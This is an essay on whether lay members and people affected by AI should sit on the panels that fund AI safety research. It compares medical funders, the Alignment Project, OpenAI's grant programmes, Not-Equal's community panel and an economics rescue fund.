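# Lay members and people affected by AI on the panels that fund AI safety research

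## How funding panels work and what a lay member can change

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. It covers harms that people already suffer, such as a welfare office's software wrongly flagging a claimant for fraud, and catastrophic risks, such as a very capable system escaping human control. Governments, charities and companies fund much of this research through grants. To choose among applicants, they usually convene a funding panel, which scores, discusses and ranks proposals. Most panel members are researchers, and their assessment of proposals in their own or a related field is called peer review.

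Some funders also seat lay members, who are not researchers in the field. A lay member may be an affected party, meaning someone the problem under study has harmed or could harm, or someone who represents such people. The practice is most common in medicine, where most large funders now involve patients in at least some of their grants. No grant programme in technical AI safety appears to give affected people a vote, and the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for such research, leaves funding decisions to experts. Most of what follows therefore comes from health and engineering grants, and it is unclear whether it holds for AI safety.

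### The steps of a grant round

Funders differ in detail but share a basic procedure, which *Review of Peer Review* (Kolarz, Vingre and colleagues, 2023) sets out for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder. The funder first publishes a call, which states the subject, the money available and the criteria for judging. Researchers send in proposals, and the funder's staff reject those that break the rules of the call. Two or three outside experts review each remaining proposal. A panel then meets to discuss the proposals, using the reviews, and ranks them. Finally, a board or senior manager approves the list.

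Fifty consortia in Norway recently competed for a share of 1.3 billion kroner to set up national AI centres. The competition covered AI research in general, with safety at most a part of it. Expert panels assessed the applications, a board of the Research Council of Norway considered the results, and six consortia won in June 2025. Krumsvik and Johansen (2026) estimate in *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations* that their own losing application took about half a year of one person's full-time work.

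Panels turn opinions into a ranking in different ways. Some argue until they agree. At NHMRC, Australia's public funder of medical research, panel members discuss applications but score them independently, without trying to reach a common view. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) averages the scores of all voting reviewers (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). A lay member with a vote moves every averaged result a little, but their influence on a consensus decision may range from large to none, depending on how persuasive or timid they are.

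The next step is the funding line, the score or rank below which proposals get no money. About half of the NIH's institutes used to fix this line in advance, according to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. The NIH no longer allows this, and directors now weigh the scores together with factors such as career stage, geography and the budget (NIH, 2026). A lay member's vote that lifts a proposal above a binding line gets it funded, but when directors can depart from the ranking, the same vote is one consideration among several, and a well-argued written comment might influence them as much.

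A lay member can probably influence the outcome most for proposals near the funding line. Kolarz and colleagues report growing evidence that panels reliably spot the very best proposals and the hopeless ones, but that their choices become arbitrary in the upper middle of the ranking. Scientists have the weakest grounds for preferring one proposal to another there, so an argument about who would benefit could decide the choice without overriding a firm scientific judgement.

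Lay people can influence what gets funded well before the panel meets. For *Patient participation in research funding*, den Oudendammer, Noordhoek and colleagues (2019) surveyed and interviewed staff at 19 Dutch health funds. Ten funds involved patients in choosing research topics, eight during the call and proposal writing, and fourteen or fifteen (the paper gives both figures) in judging proposals. In one example of choosing topics, patients draw up possible topics in focus groups, and a wider circle of supporters ranks them online. The fund then reconciles the result with the priorities of doctors and researchers, and pays only for work on the top five topics. These patients help to rule out whole classes of research without ever seeing a proposal, whereas patients who join at the judging stage can only choose from what scientists have already proposed.

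### Five degrees of power

In the 1960s Sherry Arnstein, then at the US housing department, drew up a "ladder of citizen participation" that is still the usual starting point for comparing such arrangements. Gibson, in *Participatory Grantmaking*, a paper for the Ford Foundation, summarises its eight rungs. They run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and Arnstein classed the middle rungs, where citizens hear and speak but others decide, as tokenism. On a research panel tokenism means including lay members for appearance, without giving them influence. For grants a shorter scale of five degrees is enough:

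1. Advising on the call. Lay people help to choose the topics or the criteria, and the funder decides how much of their advice to take.
2. Commenting on proposals. They read the proposals, or plain-language summaries, and send remarks to the panel, which may ignore them.
3. Scoring one criterion. They give marks, but only on matters such as relevance to patients, while researchers mark the science.
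4. Voting on the whole score. Their mark for the proposal as a whole counts like a scientist's, as the marks of patients do in a medical research programme of the US Defense Department.
5. Deciding alone. A panel without researchers or donors picks the winners.

Real schemes often span more than one of these degrees. *How and why funders support engaged research* describes how PCORI, an American funder of research comparing medical treatments, splits its scoring. Researchers score five criteria, while patients and other stakeholders score three: the potential to improve care, the focus on patients and the engagement of patients in the project. Both groups join the final review, and then staff and the board decide the awards. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* (Recio-Saucedo, Crane and colleagues, 2022) collects other schemes in which experts review the proposals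 first and trained community members then review them for relevance. If a proposal must pass both rounds, the community members hold something like a veto, but they cannot rescue a project that the experts have already rejected.

Letting lay members decide alone is the rarest degree of involvement in research funding, but it has a longer record in charity. There it is part of participatory grantmaking, in which a funder lets the communities the money is meant to serve decide on grants. In a 2007 programme of the Case Foundation, an American charity, members of the public chose the top 100 finalists from thousands of applications without input from the foundation, using criteria they had developed with its staff. The programme funded local civic projects, so the reviewers did not have to judge research methods.

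It can be hard to tell which degree of influence a funder has granted. Den Oudendammer and colleagues found no official policy at the Dutch funds on how to weigh the patients' verdict against the scientific board's. In some cases only one patient, or none, might be in the room for the final decision. Gibson treats informing, consulting, involving and deciding as tools for different circumstances rather than as a ranking from bad to good. Gibson has a point, since advice on a call for proposals can shape more research than one vote in twenty. But a funder can ignore advice, and an adviser then has no recourse, not even the one vote that a voting member would have.

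### Who the lay member is

"Lay member" can mean people with very different reasons for being on a panel. *Public involvement in health research systems* (Miller, Patton and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 45 papers and policy reports and found two main groups: patients, who know an illness from experience, and communities, whose shared history or disadvantage gives them collective knowledge. Disinterested members of the general public appeared only occasionally. For AI, it helps to separate three kinds of people. The examples below are hypothetical.

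A funder calling for research on automated decisions in welfare could consider three different people for its panel. A citizen chosen at random from the electoral roll has no particular stake in the subject and can ask what an ordinary taxpayer would want to know. A benefits claimant whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud has lived experience, which is knowledge gained by going through the problem under study. She knows how the accusation arrived, whom she could phone and how long she went without money. A lawyer at a digital rights organisation may never have lost a payment but has handled a hundred appeals and knows which failures recur. The lawyer will probably argue best in a meeting, but her employer has positions to defend and may want a grant from the same fund.

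The distinction between lay members and affected people works less well for catastrophic risks. Nobody has experienced a loss of control over an advanced AI system, and almost everyone would be exposed to one, so a citizen chosen by lot is as much an affected party as anyone else.

### Reasons and doubts

The most common reason for including lay members and affected people is that they know things about harm that researchers do not. Staff at the Dutch funds expected that working with patients would show them what matters to patients and so lead to better decisions. In *Peer review and the ex ante assessment of societal impacts*, Holbrook and Frodeman (2011) ask who counts as a peer when a panel has to judge benefits to society, and why a scientist who studies the genetics of grasses should be a better judge of social good than the person who mows the grass.

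Others argue that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect their lives. A funder who accepts this argument would keep lay members even if they never changed a grant. Funders also hope to gain public trust. Several Dutch funds, which rely largely on donations, said they could justify their choices to donors more easily when patients had taken part. The claims about knowledge and trust need evidence, and Gibson concedes that the case for better grants still lacks the solid body of evidence that some funders want.

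Doubts about technical competence come mostly from scientists. *Does the Inclusion of Non-academic Reviewers Make any Difference* (Luo, Ma and Shankar, 2021) examines science and engineering grants in Ireland, where people from outside universities helped judge what projects would do for society. Some academic reviewers feared that these colleagues would not fully understand the research and would avoid risky or surprising ideas. This fear is partly justified in AI safety, where a proposal may concern a model's internal calculations and be several steps from practical use. Kolarz and colleagues also think non-academic reviewers are poorly suited to judging purely basic research.

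A funder can address part of this doubt by asking lay members only questions they are equipped to answer. Some Dutch patients who received full proposals got absorbed in scientific details that other reviewers were there to assess, which is one argument for giving lay members summaries and a clear list of questions. *Development of a standard form for assessing research grant applications* presents such a list, with 41 items in 12 categories that include relevance, safety, privacy and the burden on participants. Experts also have gaps in their knowledge. Krumsvik and Johansen, whose proposal concerned AI in education, complain that the Norwegian panel lacked the right expertise to assess it. This is weak evidence about that panel, because they are disappointed applicants and had no access to its discussions, but specialists judging work outside their field do face some of the same difficulty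 as lay members.

Another worry is whether a few people can represent everyone concerned, and theories of representation disagree on this. The Dutch funds wanted patients who could see beyond their own illness and reason about complex matters, but worried that this meant choosing the well educated and leaving out those most in need. Patients also need enough training to follow the discussion, though some staff feared that too much would make them start to think like professionals.

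Involving lay members also costs money. Miller and colleagues list information, training and support among the expenses, and note that funders may not foresee or value them. Recruitment takes effort too, because people outside universities have almost no career incentive to review proposals.

### Two effects to look for

Lay members might change which proposals are funded. They might also change how the scientists on the panel judge social impact, meaning a project's good or bad effects on people outside research. Either could happen without the other, since a panel may have a much better discussion and still fund the same projects, or lay votes may change which projects are funded without changing any scientist's opinion.

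The change in winners is easier to measure, at least in principle. A funder can keep the lay scores separate, recalculate the ranking without them and count the proposals that move above or below the funding cutoff. This misses any influence lay members had through discussion, since the scientists heard them before scoring. Some changes may also be due to chance. If a mixed panel funds four projects that a panel of scientists had turned down, a second panel of scientists might also have swapped four, because the order in the upper middle of the ranking is arbitrary. A fair test therefore needs to compare two panels of scientists as well.

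No such recalculation exists for a change in scientists' judgement. Researchers seldom get into panel meetings, and those who do can record what people say but not what they have come to believe. Abma-Schouten, Gijbels and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of research proposals by peer review panels*, observed ten meetings at two Dutch health funders. Scientific arguments outnumbered those about relevance to society, and more diverse panels used a wider range of arguments, which mostly benefited the societal ones. The extra arguments may have come from the extra kinds of member. Even when a scientist makes them, the reason may be courtesy to a patient on the panel.

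The Irish study comes closer to a comparison. Luo and colleagues analysed 164 review reports from 2014 to 2016 and found that mixed panels wrote longer reviews than academics alone, with broader and more concrete points about impact. But the mixed panels of 2014 and 2015 discussed only impact, whereas the academics of 2016 judged science and impact together, which could by itself explain their shorter comments. The academics also all came from abroad, while most of the non-academics were local, so the mixed panels' better grasp of Irish beneficiaries may owe more to where members came from than to their professions. The non-academics were stakeholders, but they came mainly from industry and government, and few resembled the wrongly accused claimant.

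There is also no agreed standard for deciding whether a scientist's judgement has improved. Derrick and Samuel (2016), in *The Evaluation Scale*, interviewed 62 people who were about to assess the social impact of finished health research for a national audit of British universities. Their views ranged from putting the quality of the research first to putting its effect on society first. Derrick and Samuel held the interviews before the assessment began because panels quickly develop a culture of their own. A study of lay members would need similar baseline interviews, a comparison group of scientists who served on panels without lay members, and ideally a later round in which both groups judge new proposals with no lay member present.

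## The Alignment Project: AI safety grants chosen by experts

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, the part of AI safety research aimed at making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, launched it in July 2025 with other governments, charities and technology companies as partners. It focuses mainly on catastrophic risk from future systems. Unlike the medical programmes, it funds AI safety research, so it provides direct evidence of how the field chooses projects.

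The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most grants were meant to be between £50,000 and £1 million. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The fund began with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, with about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

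### From 800 applications to 60

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and their approach, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. The institute set out five criteria for judging these in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*:

1. Relevance. The proposal must fit the fund's aims and, preferably, its list of research priorities.
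2. Feasibility. The objectives and methods must be clear, and the plan realistic for the time and money requested.
3. Innovation. The work must go beyond small improvements to what exists.
4. Actionability. The project must have tangible outputs and a plan for getting them to people who can use them, with some thought for what industry or regulators need.
5. Team. The researchers must have the expertise and track record to deliver, and a reasonable budget.

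A proposal had to pass all five criteria, so a brilliant idea could not make up for a weak team. Experts called "research sponsors" applied the criteria at this stage. The institute also assigned them to help the shortlisted applicants, and over about four weeks they worked with each one on the research plan, the risks and the costs.

The sponsors then withdrew, because the institute did not want them arguing for projects they had helped to write. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a separate panel reviewed the full applications in the second stage and made recommendations, and a selection board made the funding decisions. The institute's later announcement refers to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which are probably the same two bodies under different names.

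About 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications were rejected at the first stage, before the panel met. An applicant's chance of funding was about 7 per cent at the outset and nearly 60 per cent after shortlisting. The published timetable allowed one week, from 10 to 17 September 2025, between the deadline and the first results. If the institute kept to it, the sponsors had very little time to consider who might benefit from each of 800 projects. A lay member who joined only for the final panel would have seen 101 proposals that experts had already chosen and partly rewritten.

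The expert panel may not have had the final say either. Under the guidance, each funder in the coalition could also review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services were partners from the start, so they had this right throughout the round. The guidance does not require funders to publish their criteria.

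OpenAI joined later and describes its role differently. It states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its $7.5 million does not influence the selection process and pays for more of the projects that reviewers have already vetted. The two accounts are compatible, since a funder can decline to use a right it has. But when several funders share a list of approved projects, someone still has to match money to projects, and it would be useful to know whether companies had a say in that. Lay members' votes on the panel would count for less if a company could apply a further test afterwards.

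### The advisers and the missing lay member

Seven people sit on the project's advisory board, and all of them work in research:

- Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal
- Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist at Berkeley
- Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University
- Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind
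- Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science at New York University
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation

The board's powers are vague. The UK AI Security Institute writes on the project's website that the advisers "guide the direction and research focus", while the government wrote in a February 2026 press release that they lead the project. Neither description includes a role in deciding individual grants. The institute does not name the members of the assessment panel or the selection board in its guidance to applicants, so readers cannot check their backgrounds. But the guidance does not provide for a lay member or an affected party at any stage, and the public does not reach even the first degree on the five-degree scale of power, advising on the call.

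Some of the advisers have other ties to the fund. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted in 2025 that Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI became a funder some months later. For ideas beyond its own list, the institute points applicants to research agendas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, two of which employ an adviser. The people who set the direction, pay for the work and carry it out therefore overlap a good deal. This is not evidence of favouritism, since the institute undertook to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and in a young field the best advisers will often know, employ or be the best applicants.

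The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, which could have tried something different, but it seems not to have happened. On the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grant programmes. Only the 2025 rules are therefore available to judge.

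### What won, and whose harm the criteria could register

The funded work is mostly mathematical or technical. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues apply the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. One of their questions is what happens when a system can remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford want to make the outcome of training more predictable. A team in Germany will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

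Four more projects each received $165,000 for a first year through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Zhijing Jin uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Linglong Kong asks whether corrective training after a system's release can be trusted as a safety measure. Yonatan Kahn studies how models learn by generating artificial physics data with known answers. Bei Jiang estimates the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing.

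A wrongly accused benefits claimant would probably add little to a discussion of most of these projects, though Jiang's may be an exception. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, and all the failures affect speakers of one language, who make up a thousandth of its users. Their failure rate is one in a thousand. A statistician could spot the problem, but a speaker of that language is more likely to ask how the failures are spread, and that question would change what the project measures.

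Of the five criteria, only relevance and actionability might have rewarded such a change. For relevance, the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the goal as preventing AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", which is about harm to everyone together. A reviewer could count harm to one group under that heading but has no instruction to do so. For actionability, applicants had to explain how they would share findings with "key stakeholders" and how the work fitted the needs of industry or regulators. People whom an AI system has harmed could be stakeholders, but the guidance does not mention them. The online version of the criteria, the Institute's *How to apply*, is slightly broader and accepts outputs that contribute to "real-world applications" or policy recommendations.

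The feasibility criterion mentions potential risks, but in context these are risks to completing the research. The team criterion could in principle credit lived experience as expertise, but a reviewer looking for a track record is more likely to count publications, and the application form asked for five research outputs. Since a proposal had to pass every criterion, a study of software that wrongly accuses welfare claimants would probably have failed on relevance before anyone weighed its benefits.

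That may be a reasonable division of labour. The institute has run a separate programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, on the risks of putting AI into systems such as healthcare, finance and energy grids. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists 20 funded projects. Those subjects are closer to harms that people already suffer, so a lay panel would have had more relevant experience to draw on.

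### Two programmes at OpenAI

OpenAI has also given grants of its own, and has treated affected people quite differently in two of its programmes.

The first concerns AI and mental health, which counts as AI safety research if the term includes present harms. In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million for independent studies of the risks and benefits. It said in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) that it was particularly interested in teams that combine technical researchers with mental health experts or people with lived experience. It hoped for results such as summaries of such people's views and research on slang that automatic filters for mental health topics may miss. A panel of "internal researchers and experts" judged the more than 1,000 entries.

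So OpenAI recognised that people who have been through a mental health crisis know things its researchers do not, and wanted that knowledge in the projects, but it gave them no role in choosing which projects to fund. The omission is more striking here than at the Alignment Project because the usual excuse, that the work is too technical, applies only to part of the call. Someone who once turned to a chatbot in a crisis could probably judge whether a study's questions were worth asking. OpenAI also has a stake in the answers, since the research was meant to inform its safety work and some of it might reflect badly on its products. An outside member with a vote would have been some protection against a preference for comfortable questions, though there is no evidence that the panel had such a preference.

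The second programme, the People-First AI Fund, is charitable and funds very little safety research. It gives money to American non-profits such as local newsrooms, arts groups and legal aid organisations, mostly to explore uses of AI. Before it opened in 2025, a commission on OpenAI's non-profit work held listening sessions with more than 100 organisations and more than 500 people, according to OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025). The first call gave priority to groups that involve residents in designing their projects.

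About 3,000 non-profits applied. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. So although communities helped to shape the call, they had no vote on the grants. The first grants gave $40.5 million to 208 organisations, and the board later directed another $9.5 million, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and Digital Watch's *People-First AI Fund awards support to 208 US nonprofits*.

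For 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, committed another $50 million and revised the fund's subjects and rules, partly in response to feedback from communities. The 2025 rules excluded organisations that pass grants on to others, but the foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) admits some of them, including community foundations. These organisations choose the final recipients within the fund's subjects, so the change could move real decisions outside the foundation. The same call excludes research centres at universities and think tanks housed in larger institutions. In October the foundation named 163 recipients in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

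OpenAI consulted the public about $100 million of charity but left $2 million of research to its own staff and experts. This is defensible, because a legal aid group knows what its clients need, while a research panel has to decide whether a study would produce a reliable answer. But the mental health grants needed both kinds of judgement. PCORI, an American medical funder, gets both by splitting its scoring between researchers and patients.

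### Who gives the private money

Private funders matter more in AI safety than in most sciences. Transformer, an outlet that covers AI, estimated in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment work in the previous year. Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder in the area and Transformer's main backer. The Alignment Project's launch budget was worth about $20 million. When a few organisations supply so much of the money, the backgrounds of their reviewers can shape the field. If most of those reviewers trained in the same research community, they will tend to agree on which problems are serious and what a good applicant looks like, and adding more reviewers from that community will not correct the blind spots they share.

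The evidence on how far funders favour academic researchers is mixed. At the Alignment Project, a lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students. Career changers could apply, but the institute warned that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant work. But it also offered to pair independent researchers with an organisation that could receive the money, and it sought applicants from fields with no history of alignment research. The winners included economists and physicists, which suggests that the institute was serious about recruiting from other fields.

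A private call from 2026 is even more open. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, and it invites "researchers, writers, builders and conveners". The subject is policy, so academic credentials may matter less than they would for a mathematical proposal. But neither programme is as open to new kinds of judge as it is to new kinds of applicant. An economist brings different methods to alignment, but probably has no more experience of being harmed by an automated decision than a computer scientist.

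### The case for panels of experts alone

The best argument for the Alignment Project's arrangement is that the work is difficult. The Stanford project, for example, concerns optimisers, the rules a computer follows to adjust a model's very large number of values step by step during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein and Ganguli propose an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, and plan to test whether it works at a meaningful scale. A reviewer has to decide whether the mathematics is likely to hold for a large model, and whether predictability would help anyone steer training towards safer results. A lay member can ask what would follow if the idea worked, but the answer would be much the same for everyone and would do little to distinguish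 this proposal from its rivals.

No panel member can be a specialist in every field the fund covers, from cryptography to cognitive science. But a mathematician can often tell whether an economics proposal is carefully argued, and few lay members could. I think this is a strong reason to leave judgments of feasibility and innovation to researchers.

 It is a weaker reason to leave them relevance and actionability, which depend partly on what people outside research need.

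Speed is the second consideration. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development. Astralis promises final decisions within eight weeks. Research funders in general are under similar pressure, and UKRI wants to at least halve its processing times by 2031 while keeping expert human judgement central to every decision. Lay members take time to recruit and brief, but the Alignment Project accepted applications for six weeks before anyone had to judge them, and a funder could do much of the briefing in that time. A standing group of trained lay members would add even less time in later rounds.

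Some proposals also contain sensitive material. A proposal on how models detect tests, for example, might help someone who wanted a dangerous model to pass them. The Alignment Project accepted studies of new threats, offered dedicated hardware where security required it, and left limits on publication to be decided case by case. Every additional reader, including a university reviewer, adds some risk of a leak. A funder can bind lay members to the same confidentiality rules as university reviewers or give them summaries without the dangerous details. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict access to certain proposals, but not to exclude lay members from all 800.

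An elected government set up the institute and answers for it, so defenders of expert panels can also argue that the public already has a voice. Voters do have a say in the decision to spend money on alignment, but they have much less say in the choice among projects, and they can't hold the coalition's companies and charities to account in the same way. It is also unclear whether anyone can represent people exposed to a future catastrophe, and a funder might prefer to have experts review social harms on others' behalf.

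If the institute wanted lay advice, the list of research priorities would be a better place for it than the final panel. The institute acknowledges that some areas on the list are more detailed than others largely because its staff and collaborators have worked on them, and that the extra detail doesn't mean those areas are more important. Lay members could comment on which harms the list leaves out without having to assess proofs, and their comments would reach applicants before the sponsors rejected 700 of them.

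## Citizens judging social impact: Not-Equal and the Economic Research Rescue Fund

Not-Equal, a British research network on digital technology and social justice, asked lay members to define social impact and then mark proposals by their own definition. Newcastle University's Open Lab led the network, which had £1.2 million for three years from the EPSRC, the British public funder of engineering research, according to the university's *Fairer online services* (2018).

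Crivellaro, Johnson and colleagues, in *Not-Equal*, list bias in algorithms among the problems the network explored. Researchers could apply in three areas: "algorithmic social justice", digital security, and fairness for businesses and workers. Not-Equal therefore comes close to AI safety research if that includes present social harms, but none of its areas concerned catastrophic risk.

The network held two funding calls. In 2019 it invited shortlisted applicants to propose pilot projects of up to £40,000. The form for Not-Equal's *Between digital platforms and the deep sea* shows that they could instead propose micro projects of up to £5,000. Ten projects shared just over £270,000, and seven more won grants in 2020. Not-Equal's *Award events* lists subjects ranging from knife crime and food security to fake news and Covid-19.

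### Criteria written from experience

The first panel started without a definition of social impact. Its members had to work one out from their own experience of social justice and digital technology, and Not-Equal's *Community Panel* gives the three criteria they chose. Research should:

1. consider and respond to the needs of a community
2. help to reduce barriers to taking part in technology and services
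3. support community cohesion.

Members marked each proposal out of 10 on each criterion and wrote a statement to go with the marks. They read only the project's title, its one-line tagline and its social impact statement, so they did not have to assess the methods.

A panel of researchers would probably have written a different list. These criteria give no points for the number of people a project might help or the chance that a government will act on the results. A project for forty people on one housing estate could score 30 out of 30. A statistical study of errors in a national fraud-detection system might protect far more people but score low because its beneficiaries are scattered and do not know each other.

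Most of the work that the Alignment Project funds would score even lower. A method for making the training of AI models more predictable serves no particular community and removes no barrier to a service, so it would score near zero however valuable it was. CoARA's *Community impact evaluation* (2026), a proposal from a coalition for reforming research assessment, recommends including people from affected communities on panels, mainly for research with a social or community impact and less for completely fundamental work. An AI safety fund that wanted lay criteria for technical projects would have to ask its panel specifically about technical research.

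In the second call, Not-Equal kept the first panel's criteria and printed them on the application form, but the third changed from "community cohesion" to "new connections between communities of interest". The new wording is easier to satisfy, since a mailing list for activists in four countries creates connections without making any neighbourhood more cohesive. Reusing the criteria saved time and let applicants see how the panel would judge them. But the new members had to apply other people's idea of social impact, although the original aim was to draw on the reviewers' own.

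Not-Equal also matched members of the second panel to proposals that fitted their experience and expertise. A hypothetical member who runs a food bank would know which ideas for distributing food have already failed, but might also want more money to go to food banks. Matching also makes scores harder to compare, since a proposal may get a low score just because its reader was strict.

### Who sat on the panel, and how much their marks counted

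Johnson and Crivellaro (2021), in *Opening research commissioning to civic participation*, describe the panellists as "distinct groups of citizens". A recruitment notice gives a better idea of who they might have been. Elliot, in *Not-Equal recruiting members for Community Panel*, asked for leaders and staff of voluntary and community groups as well as people who use services. The notice advertised meetings in July, which fits the timetable of the 2020 call. It appeared on the website of VONNE, a network of voluntary organisations in north-east England, so it was most likely to reach people who already had some contact with a charity.

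Members received £100 in shopping vouchers for attending three online discussions within a fortnight, doing preparatory work on their own and writing a review at the end. They needed an internet connection and a device with a microphone, though people without these could say so on the form and still apply. This was sensible, because a panel on digital exclusion that met only online could easily have excluded the people who knew most about it.

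The review had three steps. Academic experts assessed the proposals from the standpoint of their disciplines, and the community panel assessed social impact. The co-investigators who ran Not-Equal then weighed the reviews and awarded the money. On the five-degree scale of power, the panel's role was to score one criterion. The first panel had also written the standard for that criterion, which most lay members don't get to do.

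How much the panel's marks counted depended on the co-investigators. Suppose academics give proposal A 8 out of 10 and proposal B 7, while the community panel gives A 12 out of 30 and B 24, or 4 and 8 on the academics' scale. If both reviews count equally, B wins by 7.5 to 6. If the panel's marks make up a tenth of the total, A wins by 7.6 to 7.1. B wins whenever the panel's share is more than a fifth. Elliot mentions no fixed share, so the co-investigators may have decided case by case. If so, a strong preference on the panel could have settled a grant or made no difference to it.

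Not-Equal's own description of the panel does not name a proposal that won or lost because of it. Johnson and Crivellaro instead studied how panellists defined social impact from their own lives, how they justified their role as reviewers and what value they saw in the research. *Co-creating conditions for social justice in digital societies* (Crivellaro, Coles-Kemp and colleagues, 2025) looks back on 18 collaborations (the network's website counts 17 funded projects) and analyses how they tried to change people's relationship to power. Even very good projects would not show that the panel had picked well, because the academics might have chosen the same ones. To find out whether the panel changed the selection, someone would have to recalculate the 2019 and 2020 rankings without its marks.

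### Candour, and statements that panellists could not follow

Panellists liked applicants who admitted that a new technology could do harm as well as good. They valued "honest and humble" accounts, Johnson and Crivellaro report in *Creating a community panel to review HCI research proposals* (HCI is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers). This finding is useful for AI safety, where a technique for finding a model's weaknesses may also help someone who wants to exploit them.

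But all three of the panel's criteria concern benefits. On the 2020 form, Not-Equal asked applicants for examples of the people who would gain, the barriers the project would address and the connections it would create. It did not ask in that section who might end up worse off. Applicants competing for funding have little reason to volunteer possible harms, particularly when academic reviewers might see them as weaknesses in the plan. A funder who wants candour should probably ask directly, with a question such as "Who could this project harm, and how would you notice?", and give marks for the answer.

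The plain-language problem was more serious. Many researchers could not, or did not, explain their projects in words that the panel understood. Johnson and Crivellaro write that this lack of care confused and frustrated panellists, and left some feeling marginalised and shut out of research, even though the scheme was meant to open research up. Unclear statements also weaken the scores, since a low mark for social impact could mean that the project would do little good or only that the statement was badly written.

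The network had asked for plain language from the start. On the 2019 form, it told applicants to describe their deliverables and social impact in under 300 words "suitable for a lay audience". *Just Public Algorithms*, a proposal in that call by Pallett and Chilvers, was one of the closest in the programme to AI safety. It concerned algorithms in public services such as welfare, policing and immigration. In their answer for lay readers, Pallett and Chilvers promise a workshop for "collective foresight", an academic paper, a briefing note and the design of an "observatory".

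Elsewhere in the same application, Pallett and Chilvers explain that welfare systems have used algorithms to discourage the poorest people from claiming, and that software in Florida's justice system was more likely to recommend longer sentences for black inmates. A benefits claimant would have seen why the research mattered. But those examples are in the section on how the project fitted the network's aims, which was not among the three items that panellists read. Limiting the reading spared panellists the technical detail, but in this case it also left out the best argument for the project.

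Not-Equal rewrote the application form for 2020. Applicants now had to make their general summary understandable to the public as well, and the social impact section had its own 300-word allowance, with the criteria and the requests for examples printed above it. This change by the funder is the clearest recorded response to the panel's work. There is much less evidence of whether applicants wrote differently.

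One completed form suggests that asking for examples helped. In *ED/DE (Equally Digital/Digitally Equal)*, Armitage, Thornham and Birchall proposed to work with four cooperatives in Britain and Latin America whose activities had moved online during the pandemic. In the social impact section, they describe a group in Buenos Aires that uses rubbish to build kits for teaching electronics. Materials are so scarce that students can't take the kits home, so the project would look for cheap versions to send by post. That example is easy to picture, but in their summary, which was also meant for the general public, they ask how inequality has been reimagined as "datalogical, socio-technical and algorithmic".

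So they wrote more clearly where they were asked for an example than where they were only asked to be clear. One application is weak evidence, but asking for examples is easy and other funders could try it. They could also show lay members a simple budget breakdown. Armitage and colleagues set aside £19,000 of a £40,000 project for the four cooperatives, which a panel judging benefit to communities would surely have wanted to know.

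Since 2020, AI models have made it easy to turn a technical summary into plain English. This should mean fewer unreadable statements, but it will also make a readable statement a weaker sign that the researchers have thought about the people they want to help.

### A citizen panel for economics

In 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American research, cancelled or suspended many grants. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a non-profit, offered emergency money to some of the affected economists through the Economic Research Rescue Fund, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private charity. The fund had no particular connection with AI, but it is relevant because lay members ranked projects that scientists had already approved.

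Grants could range from $25,000 to $250,000, though the SSRC expected most requests to be below $50,000, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC Stands Up Economic Research Rescue Fund* (2025). To qualify, a project needed an NSF award from before June 2025 that the agency had since stopped, and its original proposal had to include at least one economist with a doctorate. Applicants submitted the proposal, the NSF's reviews and scores, and a letter of up to five pages addressed to the citizen panel. The letter had to explain to ordinary readers what the work was, what the money would pay for and why the project mattered to the country. The SSRC told applicants that the panel would rank projects on these letters alone.

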